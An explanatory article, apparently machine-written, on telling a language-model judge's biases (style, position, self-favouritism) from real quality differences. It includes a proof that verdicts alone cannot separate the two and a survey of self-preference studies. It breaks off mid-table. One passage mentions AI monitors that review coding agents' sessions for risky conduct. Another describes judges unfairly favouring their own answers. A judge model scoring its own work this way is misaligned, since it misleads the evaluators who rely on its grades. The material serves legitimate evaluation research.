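# Telling judge bias from real quality differences when language models grade language models

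## What can a consistent pattern in a judge's scores mean?

Many evaluations of language models now use another language model as the grader, or judge. The judge receives a question, one or more answers from the models being graded, and a description of what to look for, and it returns a score or a choice. Researchers call this practice "LLM-as-a-judge" (an LLM is a large language model). When a judge gives one graded model higher marks than another over hundreds of questions, the gap sometimes reflects a difference in the quality of the answers, which is how people usually read it. The gap can also come from the judge, for example because it prefers a certain style of writing or misses errors.

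### How a language model grades

In pointwise scoring, the judge sees one answer at a time. A typical prompt in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) asks the judge to reason step by step about the answer, then give a whole number from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity.

In pairwise comparison, the judge sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one, often with the option of a tie. Judges tend to favour an answer for its place in the prompt, so careful evaluators run each pair twice, once in each order. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) combines the two verdicts by a fixed rule. If they agree, the verdict stands; if only one is a tie, the other counts; and if they name different winners, the result is a tie. The precaution matters even with strong judges. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*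 (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to keep a consistent preference in nearly a quarter of difficult cases.

The two formats, scoring answers and choosing a winner, do not always agree. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini grade pairs of good answers to 29 tasks, 50 times in each format. The average scores of the two answers in a pair differed by only 0.19 points out of 10 with the first judge and 0.36 with the second, yet both judges kept naming winners when prompted to choose.

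Either format can include a reference answer, which helps most on factual questions where the judge may not know the answer. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) measured the benefit for pointwise scoring by taking the higher-scoring answer of each pair as the judge's choice and comparing it with a human label. Averaged over 11 open models, judges matched the label 73.6% of the time with a reference and 67.8% without one. A rubric gives the judge looser help, as a list of criteria to check off, usually one by one.

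### Why the practice spread, and where it is now

In *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) reviewed widely cited papers on model judges and found that their use rests on four common assumptions: that a model can stand in for a human grader, that it grades well, that it scales, and that it costs less than human grading. They argue that the use of model judges has grown faster than the evidence for all four.

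Benchmarks are the most visible use of model judges. The current version of the Intelligence Index, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, combines nine evaluations. Five of them involve a judge, and those five carry 60% of the weight. GPT-5.6 Luna checks answers against a key on HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 hard academic questions, and against a rubric on GDP.pdf, which tests work with long documents. On AA-Briefcase, a test of office work, part of the score comes from pairwise comparisons by Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

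Judges also supply the reward in training. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, give the usual formula, which adds up the weights of the criteria that the judge marks as true and divides by the sum of the positive weights. If a medical rubric has criteria worth 5 and 3 points and a penalty of 2 for dangerous advice, an answer that meets only the first criterion but contains the dangerous advice earns (5 − 2) / 8 = 0.375. Training pushes the model towards answers with higher rewards, so the model can learn the judge's errors. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that changing the judge altered the trained model even when the rubric stayed the same.

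Monitoring is a newer use. OpenAI's *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how reasoning models can search real conversations for misbehaviour that nobody had thought to test for. OpenAI also has GPT-5.4 Thinking review the finished sessions of its internal coding agents and pass suspicious cases to people (Tarre, 2026, *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*).

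### Terms

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | How good an answer is on the property that the evaluation says it measures | In a test of factual accuracy, a clumsy answer with no false statements has high quality |
| Judge bias | A systematic part of a judge's scores that does not come from quality | In the same test, the judge adds 0.3 points to any answer with bullet points |
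| Severity | How strict a judge is towards all answers alike | Two judges grade the same answers; one averages 3.2 and the other 4.1 |
| Style preference | A judge's liking for features of presentation, such as length, lists or a confident tone | Of two answers with the same facts, the longer one gets the higher score |
| Reference standard | An outside measure of quality | An answer key, a set of software tests, ratings by doctors |
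| Sensitivity | The share of correct answers that the judge passes | The judge passes 90 of 100 correct answers: 0.90 |
| Specificity | The share of wrong answers that the judge fails | The judge fails 80 of 100 wrong answers: 0.80 |

"Bias" has no definite meaning until someone states which property the scores should measure. Giving extra points for bullet points is a bias in a test of accuracy but may be proper in a test of readability. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about edits. Rewriting a scientific claim in a more casual register should not change a verdict on whether the claim goes beyond its evidence, but it should change a verdict on tone.

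In practice, the property being scored is often vague. Chehbouni and colleagues compared how different papers explained "fluency" to judges tested on SummEval, a benchmark of summaries. In the original instructions, fluency means that individual sentences are well written and grammatical. One later paper adds spelling, punctuation and word choice, and another gives no definition. Two people could disagree about whether the same fluency scores show bias because they mean different things by "fluency".

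Reference standards also contain errors. Feng and colleagues cite agreement of only 66% and 63% between human annotators on two well-known preference datasets. Some studies build the standard from the verdicts of other judges. Zhang and colleagues, for example, treated the majority vote of GPT-OSS-120B, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 as correct. A judge that makes the same mistakes as those three would look more accurate than it is.

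### A gap of half a point

Suppose a benchmark is meant to measure factual accuracy, and a judge scores two models' answers to the same questions from 1 to 5. Model A averages 4.4 and model B averages 3.9, and the averages barely change when the evaluators run the judge again. At least six explanations could account for the gap, alone or in combination. Uniform severity is not one of them, because a judge that takes the same amount off every score lowers both averages and leaves the gap at 0.5.

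The obvious explanation is that A is more accurate. If so, A should also score higher against an answer key, and the gap in the judge's scores should come mainly from questions that B gets wrong. The gap should remain after both models' answers are edited into the same format, and competent judges from other developers should find it too.

Suppose A and B are equally accurate, but A writes in a style the judge favours. A would then score higher even on questions that both models answer correctly. The gap would shrink if an editor rewrote B's answers in A's style without changing the facts. A second judge would be a weak test, since it may well favour the same style.

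The gap is harder to interpret if the judge is A itself, or a close relative such as another model from the same developer. If favouritism contributes to the gap, it should narrow under an unrelated judge and might reverse under a relative of B. Artificial Analysis draws its AA-Briefcase judges from three developers for this reason. But a model that solves more problems than its rivals will also rightly choose its own solutions more often. In their 2025 study, Chen and colleagues therefore used mathematics, factual and coding questions with checkable answers, to check whether the judge's own answer deserved to win.

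The judge may also share A's mistakes without being related to A. For example, both may have learned the same wrong date for a treaty. The judge then passes A's answer because it matches the date the judge would have given, and fails B's answer, which may be right. In that case, A's undeserved marks should cluster on questions the judge would itself get wrong in the same way. Adding a reference answer to the prompt should remove much of the gap between A's and B's scores, while rewriting the answers in a different style should barely change it.

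The judge may also be unable to tell whether an answer is right, in which case its scores must depend on something else, such as length, formatting or a confident tone. How likely this is depends heavily on the judge. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges in March and April 2026, partly on JudgeBench, a set of 350 items with objectively correct verdicts. They measured agreement using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement at the level of chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Mixtral 8x22B reached 0.271 and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.875. With a weaker judge, the gap would probably widen on harder questions, and planting an error in a good answer would often leave its score unchanged.

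Surface cues can also make such a judge look more competent than it is. In a 2026 study by Chen and colleagues, simple predictors that used only the surface form of the answers reproduced 55% to 67% of the labels in five public datasets. A judge could therefore agree with the labels more often than chance without assessing any of the content.

The last explanation concerns fabrication, which is invented content that an answer presents as true, such as a false fact or a citation to a work that does not exist. The judge may miss A's fabrications more often than B's, perhaps because A's are more plausible. In a simplified example, the judge gives 5 to every answer it passes and 1 to every answer it fails. Both models answer 75% of the questions correctly, and their other answers contain fabrications. The judge passes 90% of the correct answers from either model, but it passes 70% of the answers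 with fabrications from A and 20% of those from B. A's pass rate is then 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.7 = 0.85, and B's is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.725. A therefore averages 4.4 and B averages 3.9, although the two models are equally accurate.

Checking the claims in the passed answers against sources would detect this. The gap should also narrow once the judge can consult those sources, but many judges cannot. On GDP.pdf, for example, the judge at Artificial Analysis sees the task, the answer and one criterion, but not the document the answer is about. The rubric may cover the important facts, but an invented detail that no criterion mentions has a good chance of going unnoticed.

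All of these checks need something beyond more scores from the same judge on the same answers, since such scores alone provably cannot separate the explanations. Even a change of judge is hard to interpret by itself. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the judges on three of its evaluations with GPT-5.6 Luna and updated another evaluation at the same time. Most models moved by less than a point on the index, but Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7. The totals don't show whether the old judges were unfair to that model, the new one is generous to it, or the updated evaluation accounts for the rise.

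### Why repeating the test does not decide

A recurring gap shows that the judge consistently scores A higher, but not that A is better. In measurement theory, a measurement is reliable if repeating it gives the same result, and valid if the result reflects the property it is supposed to measure. Chehbouni and colleagues link random error to lower reliability and systematic error to lower validity.

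Each score is the sum of the answer's quality, a systematic error and a random error. Random errors raise some scores and lower others, so they largely cancel in an average. If each model's scores scatter independently by about 0.8 points, the typical chance error in the gap between the two models' averages is 0.8 × √(2/n), where n is the number of answers from each model. That is 0.11 points for 100 answers and 0.011 for 10,000. A systematic error in favour of one model does not cancel. If it shifts the gap by 0.3 points with 100 answers, it still shifts it by 0.3 with 10,000, and the larger sample makes people more confident in the wrong number.

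Combining repeated runs reduces the effect of random variation in a judge's verdicts, which can be large. In Yagubyan's experiment, an average of 13.6% of pairwise verdicts differed from the judge's majority verdict for the same pair. On average, a majority vote over 11 runs was enough to match the majority verdict of all 50 runs with 95% probability, but that verdict may itself be mistaken.

Of the judges that Norman and colleagues tested, Qwen 3 8B had both the highest repeatability (0.992 out of 1) and the strongest position bias. Every pair appeared in both orders, so the first answer should have won half the time, but its share was off by 19 percentage points. A judge that always chose the first answer would be perfectly repeatable, so a high repeatability score does not rule out position bias. The bias is avoidable, since the best judges in the study had almost none (0.004 for Claude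 Opus 4.6).

*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) found the same gap between consistency and agreement with people in pointwise scoring by small, older judges. Llama-3-8B scored 300 answers three times each and gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of them. Its scores were 23 points too high on a 100-point scale and correlated at only 0.275 with the average of nine human raters, who agreed closely with one another. If the judge overrated every model by the same 23 points, the error would cancel in a comparison. The weak correlation is more serious because it means the judge often ranked the answers differently from the people.

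A change that improves reliability can reduce accuracy. When Zhang and colleagues asked judges for a rating from 0 to 10 instead of a true-or-false verdict, agreement between repeated runs rose in seven of eight settings, but accuracy fell in all four settings that used GPT-OSS-20B as the judge. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) shows that some standard reliability coefficients depend on the set of answers as well as on the judge, so a mediocre judge can get a high coefficient on a set that mixes excellent and hopeless answers.

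A 2026 study by Chen and colleagues compares a judge that never changes its verdict to a thermometer stuck at one reading, which is perfectly stable. They tested seven judges with two kinds of small edit to a text, and human annotators decided which edits should matter. The judges kept their verdict after 94.5% of the edits that should have made no difference, but changed it after only 31.9% of the edits that should have changed it. Judges like these could return 4.4 and 3.9 on every run and still miss most of the differences that the benchmark is meant to measure.

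## Can the scores alone separate bias from quality?

Verdicts from one judge on a fixed set of answers cannot separate bias from quality, however many verdicts there are. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proves this for pairwise comparisons. The result applies to a common correction in which evaluators record a feature of each answer, such as its length, estimate how strongly the judge favours it, and subtract the estimate to get a "debiased" score. The verdicts alone cannot determine how much to subtract, because they don't show how much of the judge's preference for the feature is bias.

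### The proof

The proof uses the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to turn pairwise verdicts into a ranking. The model gives each answer i a value θᵢ, and the chance that answer i beats answer j depends only on the difference between their values:

P(i beats j) = σ(θᵢ − θⱼ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Two answers with equal values each win half the time. An answer whose value is 0.5 higher than its rival's has a 62% chance of winning, and one whose value is 1 higher has a 73% chance. Adding the same constant to every value doesn't affect these chances, which depend only on the differences between values, and it leaves the ranking unchanged.

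To allow for bias, Xu and colleagues add two terms. When i comes first in the prompt,

P(i beats j) = σ(θᵢ − θⱼ + c(xᵢ − xⱼ) + κ)

Here x is the style feature, for example 1 for a long answer and 0 for a short one. The number c is the weight the judge gives to length, and κ is the advantage of coming first. With these terms included, θ is meant to measure quality alone.

Now take any number δ, replace each θᵢ with θᵢ + δxᵢ, and replace c with c − δ. The expression inside σ becomes

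(θᵢ + δxᵢ) − (θⱼ + δxⱼ) + (c − δ)(xᵢ − xⱼ) + κ
= θᵢ − θⱼ + δ(xᵢ − xⱼ) + c(xᵢ − xⱼ) − δ(xᵢ − xⱼ) + κ
= θᵢ − θⱼ + c(xᵢ − xⱼ) + κ

which is what it was before. Every predicted verdict stays the same, although the qualities and the bias have both changed.

Statisticians call a quantity identified if enough data of the given kind would determine its value without further assumptions. In this model, the sum θ + cx, which Xu and colleagues call apparent quality, is identified up to the harmless constant, but θ and cx are not identified separately. Pointwise scoring has the same problem. If a score is quality plus c times length plus random error, the same replacement leaves every expected score unchanged.

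### An example with three answers

Suppose a judge's verdicts give answers P, Q and R apparent qualities of 2.0, 1.5 and 1.0. P and R are long, and Q is short. The true qualities depend on the value of c:

| Assumed c | Quality of P (long) | Quality of Q (short) | Quality of R (long) | Best answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | P |
| 0 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 | P |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | P and Q tie |
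| 1 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.0 | Q |

P is the best answer if length doesn't affect the judge's scores, but Q is best if length adds a full point. P beats Q with probability 0.62 in every row, so comparing them more times would not show which row is correct.

P still leads R by 1.0 in every row because both are long. This bias cannot change the ranking among answers that share the same style value. An evaluator also does not always need the exact value of c. Good evidence that c is below 0.5 would be enough to put P ahead of Q.

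### Why position bias escapes

An answer's position can change between comparisons, although its length cannot. Suppose coming first adds κ = 0.3 to an answer's advantage inside σ. With P first, P wins with probability σ(0.5 + 0.3) = 0.69. With Q first, Q wins with probability σ(−0.5 + 0.3) = 0.45. Applying the inverse of σ to these rates gives 0.8 and −0.2. Half their sum is 0.3, the position effect, and half their difference is 0.5, P's lead in apparent quality. The calculation works for any value of c.

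*Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) explains that a static feature, such as a tennis player's height, merges into the player's own value, but an analyst can estimate a dynamic feature, such as home advantage, because it varies from one contest to the next.

*Inference in a generalized Bradley-Terry model for paired comparisons with covariates* (2025) gives a condition that evaluators can check before they collect any verdicts. They write each planned comparison as a row in a table, with a column for each answer and each extra term, and compute the table's rank, the number of columns that are not combinations of the others. A pool of 30 answers with terms for length and position needs a rank of 31. Xu and colleagues computed a rank of only 30 for their pools because the length column is a combination of the answer columns.

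### More comparisons add nothing

Xu and colleagues also checked the result on verdicts from four small open-weight judges: Phi-4, Llama-3.1-8B, and the coding models DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B and Qwen-2.5-Coder-7B. The answers were overviews of the Moon, each made of six statements, each either true or false. Every overview had a terse version and a longer one with authoritative-sounding clauses that added no content. The 48 pools of answers ranged from 16 answers and 240 comparisons to 80 answers and 6,320 comparisons.

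For each pool, the researchers fixed c at values across a range of two units. At each value, they chose the other numbers that best fit the verdicts and recorded how well they fit. If the verdicts contained evidence about c, the fit would get worse as c moved away from its best value. Statisticians measure this loss of fit in nats, units of natural log-likelihood, and by convention a loss of about 1.9 nats rules out a value at the 95% level. The loss was 0.0000 nats in all 48 pools, at every size.

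That zero follows from the algebra rather than from anything particular to these four judges, so a frontier judge would produce it too. An earlier version of the test changed c without refitting the qualities, and the fit became much worse. That result could easily be mistaken for evidence that the data determine the judge's bias.

### What a "debiased" score contains

Software that fits this model still returns a single value of c, because analysts usually add a prior: a starting assumption about which values are plausible. Xu and colleagues use bell curves centred on zero for both the qualities and the bias. They derive the value of c that results:

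c = λN·Cov(φ, x) / (λN·Var(x) + 1/τ²)

N is the number of answers and φ is apparent quality. λ sets how close together the prior keeps the qualities, and τ sets how large a bias it allows. When τ is large, the formula reduces to the slope of a line fitted to apparent quality against length. If length has only two values, long and short, that slope is the average apparent quality of the long answers minus that of the short ones. The method therefore assumes that long and short answers are equally good on average, and counts any difference in their average apparent quality as bias.

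In the example, the long answers P and R average 1.5, and so does the short answer Q. The formula therefore gives c = 0 and P stays on top, even if the judge's length bias actually adds a full point to long answers. If we add a poor short answer, S, with an apparent quality of 0, the short answers average 0.75. Then c rises to about 0.75, P's corrected score falls to 1.25, and Q wins with 1.5. The order of P and Q has changed even though nobody has compared them again and S has no bearing on which is better.

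The correction works well when the assumption is true. Xu and colleagues built their main pools so that length and quality were almost unrelated, then measured what share of the five best answers each method found. Averaged over five judges that favor elaborate answers (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-Coder-7B, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, DeepSeek-Chat and GPT-4o-mini), the correction raised that share from 0.61 to 0.85. Removing only the part of the score that length predicts also gave 0.85, as expected if the full model is doing the same thing.

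When the assumption is false, the correction removes real quality differences. In simulations, the correction helped less as the correlation between length and quality grew, and began to do harm at a correlation between 0.22 and 0.60, depending on the set-up. With an unbiased simulated judge, it lowered the share from 0.86 to 0.79. Choosing τ from the data does not help, because it only replaces one version of the assumption with another.

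*Uncertainty Quantification of MLE for Entity Ranking with Covariates* (Fan, Hou and Yu, 2022) states the assumption as an explicit constraint. In the paper's ranking model, the part of an item's score that its features do not explain must be uncorrelated with those features. In one example, about basketball, the features include a team's ability to make three-point shots. That ability is part of being a good team, so its contribution belongs in the total score. An evaluator who debiases a judge, by contrast, removes the corresponding contribution. The equations are nearly the same in both cases, and they don't show whether a feature is part of quality or a source of bias.

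Simplicity is a poor reason to believe that a particular judge has no bias (c = 0), because that explanation is simpler only in taking fewer symbols to write down. In a similar problem, simplicity does not favour either answer. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, studied how to work out what people want from what they do, when they do not always act in their own interest. A person who pursues a goal competently behaves exactly like one who has the opposite goal and reliably does the worst thing for it. The two descriptions are about equally complex, so simplicity is no reason to prefer one over the other.

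### Older forms of the problem

Xu and colleagues say the mathematics would not surprise a specialist in psychological testing. They call their result a close relative of a problem Neyman and Scott described in *Consistent Estimates Based on Partially Consistent Observations* (1948). Suppose an astronomer measures many quantities twice each with the same instrument and wants to estimate the instrument's typical error. Each new quantity adds two measurements but also a new unknown, its true value. As a result, the usual method, maximum likelihood, settles on half the true error variance, and measuring more quantities does not correct it. Doubling the estimate does. No such rescaling can recover a judge's preference for length, because the unknown qualities absorb its effect completely.

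Economists face a related choice when they follow the same people or firms over time. According to *The behaviour of the maximum likelihood estimator* (2004), they can assume that each person's or firm's hidden characteristics are uncorrelated with the measured variables, which the paper calls "unpalatable", or drop that assumption and run into Neyman and Scott's problem.

The closest parallel comes from educational testing, where an item shows differential item functioning if people of equal ability from two groups have different chances of getting it right. Wallin and Huang (2026), in *Differential Item Functioning*, give an example with five items. Three are neutral, and the other two favour one group by 0.6 and 0.8 on the scale inside σ. Subtracting 0.8 from all five effects and raising that group's average ability by 0.8 leaves the predicted answers unchanged. Under the new description,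 though, the group is more able and four of the items are tilted against it.

Testers usually resolve this with an anchor, an item they trust to work equally well for both groups. If they wrongly pick the fifth item as the anchor, they get the second description. They can instead assume that most items are fair and choose the shift that minimizes the sum of the effects' absolute values. That recovers the right description here, but it would fail if most items shared the same bias.

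### What the result leaves open

The proof assumes that every answer has its own free quality value and one fixed style value. Leaderboards often give each graded model a single quality value instead. Length still varies among a model's answers, so its coefficient can be identified. Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, fitted such a model to verdicts by GPT-4, a judge from 2023, on the chat benchmark MT-Bench. They estimated a length coefficient of 0.163, with a 95% interval from 0.058 to 0.268, and reported it as verbosity bias. That reading assumes that a model's longer answers are no better than its shorter ones. If models write more when they have more to contribute, part of the 0.163 reflects quality.

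When the quality values are free parameters, separating bias from quality requires information from outside the verdicts, such as a reference standard. In the example, if experts establish that Q is better than P, c must be above 0.5. If their ratings put Q ahead by 0.5 on the same scale, c is 1. Xu and colleagues use a small set of trusted labels for a more limited purpose, to decide whether to apply a correction at all.

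Evaluators can also change the feature deliberately. Suppose an editor shortens P without changing its content. Both versions have the same quality, so the judge should prefer the long one with probability σ(c), which is 0.50 if c is 0 and 0.73 if c is 1. Xu and colleagues make the bias identifiable by having judges grade a terse and an elaborate version of the same content. The method works only if the edit leaves quality unchanged, which is easier to ensure for empty padding than for a worked example or a helpful heading.

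The remaining option is to state an assumption and defend it. *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) tries to separate quality from shared biases by looking for hidden factors that would explain why several judges' scores rise and fall together. Across 12 public benchmarks, it reduced error by up to 26.8% compared with other ways of combining judges. But the factors are unlabeled, so the method either assumes that the strongest shared factor is quality or uses a few human ratings to identify which one is. That assumption would be wrong if the judges agreed more about length than about merit, because the strongest factor would then be length.

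*A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026) instead assumes that all judges respond to a single scale of quality and differ only in how sharply they respond. The resulting scores are identified, but any taste that all the judges share would be part of that scale.

### Does the argument cover "written by the judge"?

With a single judge, the same proof applies to self-preference if x is 1 for answers that the judge wrote and 0 for all others. Xu and colleagues list this feature among those that their model could include. The judge's answers may win because they are better or because the judge favours them, and the verdicts alone fit both explanations equally well. The same problem affects the favouritism that Katoch and colleagues report, a bonus of 0.411 for models from GPT-4's own developer. With GPT-4 as the only judge, "same developer"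 is a fixed property of each graded model, so giving each model a single quality value does not separate the bonus from quality. How much the fit attributes to each then depends on the penalty terms that the researchers added.

Unlike an answer's length, whether the judge wrote it depends on which model is judging. Suppose models A and B grade each other's answers and their own. A leads by 1.5 points when A is the judge and by 0.5 when B is. If both judges respond to the same underlying quality, the difference of 1.0 is the sum of their biases towards their own answers. These scores don't determine the true gap, which is 1.0 if the two are equally biased, 0.5 if all the bias is A's, and 1.5 if it is all B's. An unrelated third judge could show which is right, provided it also responds to the same quality.

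That proviso is a strong one, because if A likes lists and also writes lists, its taste will look like favouritism towards its own work. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, avoided this problem by having models choose ideas instead of writing them. Ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each chose sets of 20 story ideas from the same list of 200. Every model then scored every set from 1 to 7 without knowing which model had chosen it.

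Kimi K2.6 scored its own sets 1.09 points higher than the others, but nearly every other judge rated Kimi's sets highly too. The researchers adjusted for the quality of each model's sets and the severity of each judge. Among the eight judges that used enough of the scale to tell sets apart, the average bonus for their own work was 0.003 points (95% interval −0.05 to 0.06). This rules out a sizeable average bonus on this task, but the task excluded prose by design, so a judge could still favour its own prose.

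Chae and colleagues also tested the effect of authorship labels by telling the judge that the same set was "your own selection" or came from another language model. Because the set did not change, its quality could not explain a change in score. Sets the judge had made averaged 4.92 when labeled as its own and 4.50 when labeled as another model's. Sets made by other models averaged 4.91 and 4.48 under the same labels, so the judges were responding to the label and not to any sign of their own work.

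## When answers can be checked, how much self-preference is earned?

An answer key lets researchers check whether a judge's preference for its own answers is earned. Suppose a judge votes for its own solution to a mathematics problem over a rival's. The vote is earned if only the judge's solution is right, and unearned if only the rival's is. Papers call earned self-preference "legitimate" and unearned self-preference "harmful" or "illegitimate". On checkable tasks, most votes that strong judges cast for themselves were earned, largely because strong models are usually right. When those judges were wrong, they often voted for themselves anyway, and researchers disagree about how much of that is favouritism.

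### Sorting the votes

The 2025 study by Chen and colleagues used 11 open models from 2024 as judges: five sizes of Qwen2.5, four Llama 3 models and two Gemma 2 models. Each judge compared its own answers with those of the same seven models, which ranged from Llama-3.2-1B to GPT-4o. The questions came from MATH500 (500 mathematics problems), MMLU (a sample of 1,000 multiple-choice questions about facts) and MBPP+ (short Python programming tasks whose answers can be checked with software tests). Every judge saw each pair of answers in both orders and gave its verdict as a single letter, without reasoning first.

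The main measures use only the questions on which exactly one of the two answers is right. Judge accuracy is the share of these questions on which the judge picks the right answer. Across the 11 judges, judge accuracy correlated with the judge's own accuracy at the task, at 0.795 on MATH500, 0.708 on MMLU and 0.899 on MBPP+. Judges that were better at the task also chose their own answers more often, with correlations of 0.801, 0.817 and 0.771 respectively. Qwen2.5-72B picked its own answer in 55% of all its MATH500 comparisons, and Llama-3.1-8B did so in 12%.

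Chen and colleagues conclude that good solvers are good judges, but some of this correlation would appear even if judges couldn't recognise better answers. A judge that always chose its own answer without reading either one would be right whenever that answer was right, so its accuracy as a judge would rise with its skill at the task. To see whether a judge can recognise a better answer, we have to look at the questions it answered incorrectly.

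Two further measures separate earned from unearned self-preference. The earned share is the fraction of a judge's votes for its own answers that went to a correct answer. The unearned rate is how often the judge chose its own answer when that answer was wrong and its rival's was right.

| Judge | Measure | MATH500 | MMLU | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | Earned share | 97.3% | 84.1% | 85.1% |
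| | Unearned rate | 86.2% | 73.5% | 62.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Earned share | 96.6% | 88.8% | 81.0% |
| | Unearned rate | 34.3% | 73.4% | 44.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Earned share | 76.1% | 61.2% | 48.5% |
| | Unearned rate | 29.5% | 48.1% | 65.4% |

Qwen2.5-72B's 97.3% and 86.2% on MATH500 are compatible because they have different denominators. Suppose a judge compares its own answers with another model's on 100 questions where exactly one of the two is right, and its own answer is the right one on 95. If it votes for itself every time, 95 of its 100 votes for itself are correct, so its earned share is 95%. It also votes for itself on all 5 questions it got wrong, so its unearned rate is 100%. Qwen2.5-72B came close to this pattern against the much weaker Mistral-7B, with an earned share of 99.1% and an unearned rate of 100%.

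The earned share therefore depends heavily on the opponents. When Qwen2.5-72B faced GPT-4o, the strongest of the seven, its earned share was 87.2% on MATH500 but 45.0% on MMLU and 40.0% on MBPP+. On MMLU and MBPP+, most of its votes for itself went to a wrong answer. So the finding that strong judges' votes for themselves are mostly earned holds against weaker models. It is less reassuring for a leaderboard where the leading models are close in ability and one of them is the judge.

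The 86.2% also needs care because it is a plain average of seven rates, one for each opponent. The rate was 100% against five opponents, 53.3% against GPT-4o and 50.0% against Mistral-Small. Weak opponents are seldom right when Qwen2.5-72B is wrong, so their rates rest on few questions but count as much as GPT-4o's. The results against the two strongest opponents suggest that the judge backed its own mistakes about half the time.

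### Reasoning before the verdict

Chen and colleagues then let five of the judges write out their reasoning before voting. They also tested five related models trained to reason at length, made by fine-tuning Qwen and Llama models on the output of DeepSeek-R1. Averaged over the five judges in each condition, the unearned rate fell on all three tasks:

| | MATH500 | MMLU | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|---|
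| Verdict only | 50.2% | 65.9% | 52.2% |
| Short reasoning first | 29.3% | 54.1% | 32.0% |
| Long reasoning first | 21.7% | 48.8% | 11.1% |

The first two rows can be compared directly because the same models judged the same answers. The models in the third row also wrote their own answers, so they made different mistakes, which may explain some of the further drop. The drop is smallest on MMLU. Working through a calculation can expose a mistake, but a judge that has learned a wrong date will probably recall the same date even after several paragraphs of reasoning.

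A lower unearned rate means fewer wrong verdicts, which is useful whatever the cause, but it doesn't show that the judge has become less biased toward its own answers. Reasoning may just make the judge better at mathematics, in which case it would also reject more of the wrong answers that other models wrote.

### Two ways for a judge to be wrong about itself

In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) define self-preference bias as the gap between how often a judge votes for its own answer and how often its answer deserves to win, then split the gap into two parts.

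Let a be the share of comparisons that the judge's own answer deserves to win. Let e be the average probability that it votes for itself when its answer is the better one, and u the same probability when its answer is the worse one. Then

share of votes for itself = a·e + (1 − a)·u

Subtracting a gives the bias:

bias = (1 − a)·u − a·(1 − e)

The term (1 − a)·u is unearned credit, the judge's votes for its own worse answers. The term a·(1 − e) is unrecognised merit, the votes it withholds from its own better answers.

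Suppose the judge deserves to win 70% of the time, and votes for itself with probability 0.9 when it deserves to win and 0.6 when it doesn't. Its share of votes for itself is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.81, so the bias is 0.81 − 0.70 = 0.11. Subtracting the unrecognised merit (0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07) from the unearned credit (0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18) also gives 0.11.

A judge can be useless even when its net figure shows no bias. If it votes for itself with probability 0.7 whether it is right or wrong, both parts of the net figure equal 0.21 and the bias is zero, even though its votes don't depend on quality. Roytburg and colleagues therefore focus on u, the judge's preference for itself when it is wrong.

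But a high u alone does not show favouritism. A judge that cannot follow the mathematics and guesses will vote for its own wrong answer half the time, as it would for anyone else's. And u is measured only on questions the judge itself answered wrongly, which are also likely to be questions it finds hard to judge.

### Swapping in someone else's mistake

Roytburg and colleagues propose a control that replaces the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. Suppose the right answer is 12, the judge answered 15, and a rival answered 12. The researchers first record the probability that the judge assigns to a vote for its own answer, averaged over both orders of the two answers. They then replace the judge's 15 with another model's wrong answer, such as 18, keep the rival's answer the same, and have the judge vote again.

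If the judge gives its own wrong answer 60% and the substitute 55%, its excess preference for itself on that question is 5 percentage points. When several models failed the question, the researchers use each of their answers in turn as the substitute and average the results. They repeat this for every question the judge got wrong, average the differences, and use a paired t-test to check whether the average is reliably above zero. The test statistic is the mean difference divided by its standard error, √(variance / N), where N is the number of questions the judge got wrong.

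Roytburg and colleagues applied the control to reruns of four earlier studies, including the one by Chen and colleagues. The reruns included 37,448 comparisons in all. The judges were mostly small or older models, including GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4 and the 11 from Chen and colleagues' study. The newest was Llama 4 Scout, from 2025.

| Dataset | Task | Votes for own wrong or worse answer | Excess over substitutes (points) | Results with a significant excess |
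|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | Mathematics | 21–54% | −5.1 to 20.0 | 2 of 11 |
| MMLU | Factual questions | 19–68% | −12.6 to 23.3 | 7 of 11 |
| MBPP+ | Programming | 15–50% | −0.4 to 10.3 | 7 of 11 |
| QuALITY | Reading comprehension | 30–35% | −7.6 to 6.5 | 1 of 3 |
| AlpacaEval | Following instructions | 22–50% | −2.3 to 22.9 | 5 of 8 |
| WMT19 | Translation from German | 23–42% | 3.1 to 8.1 | 3 of 3 |
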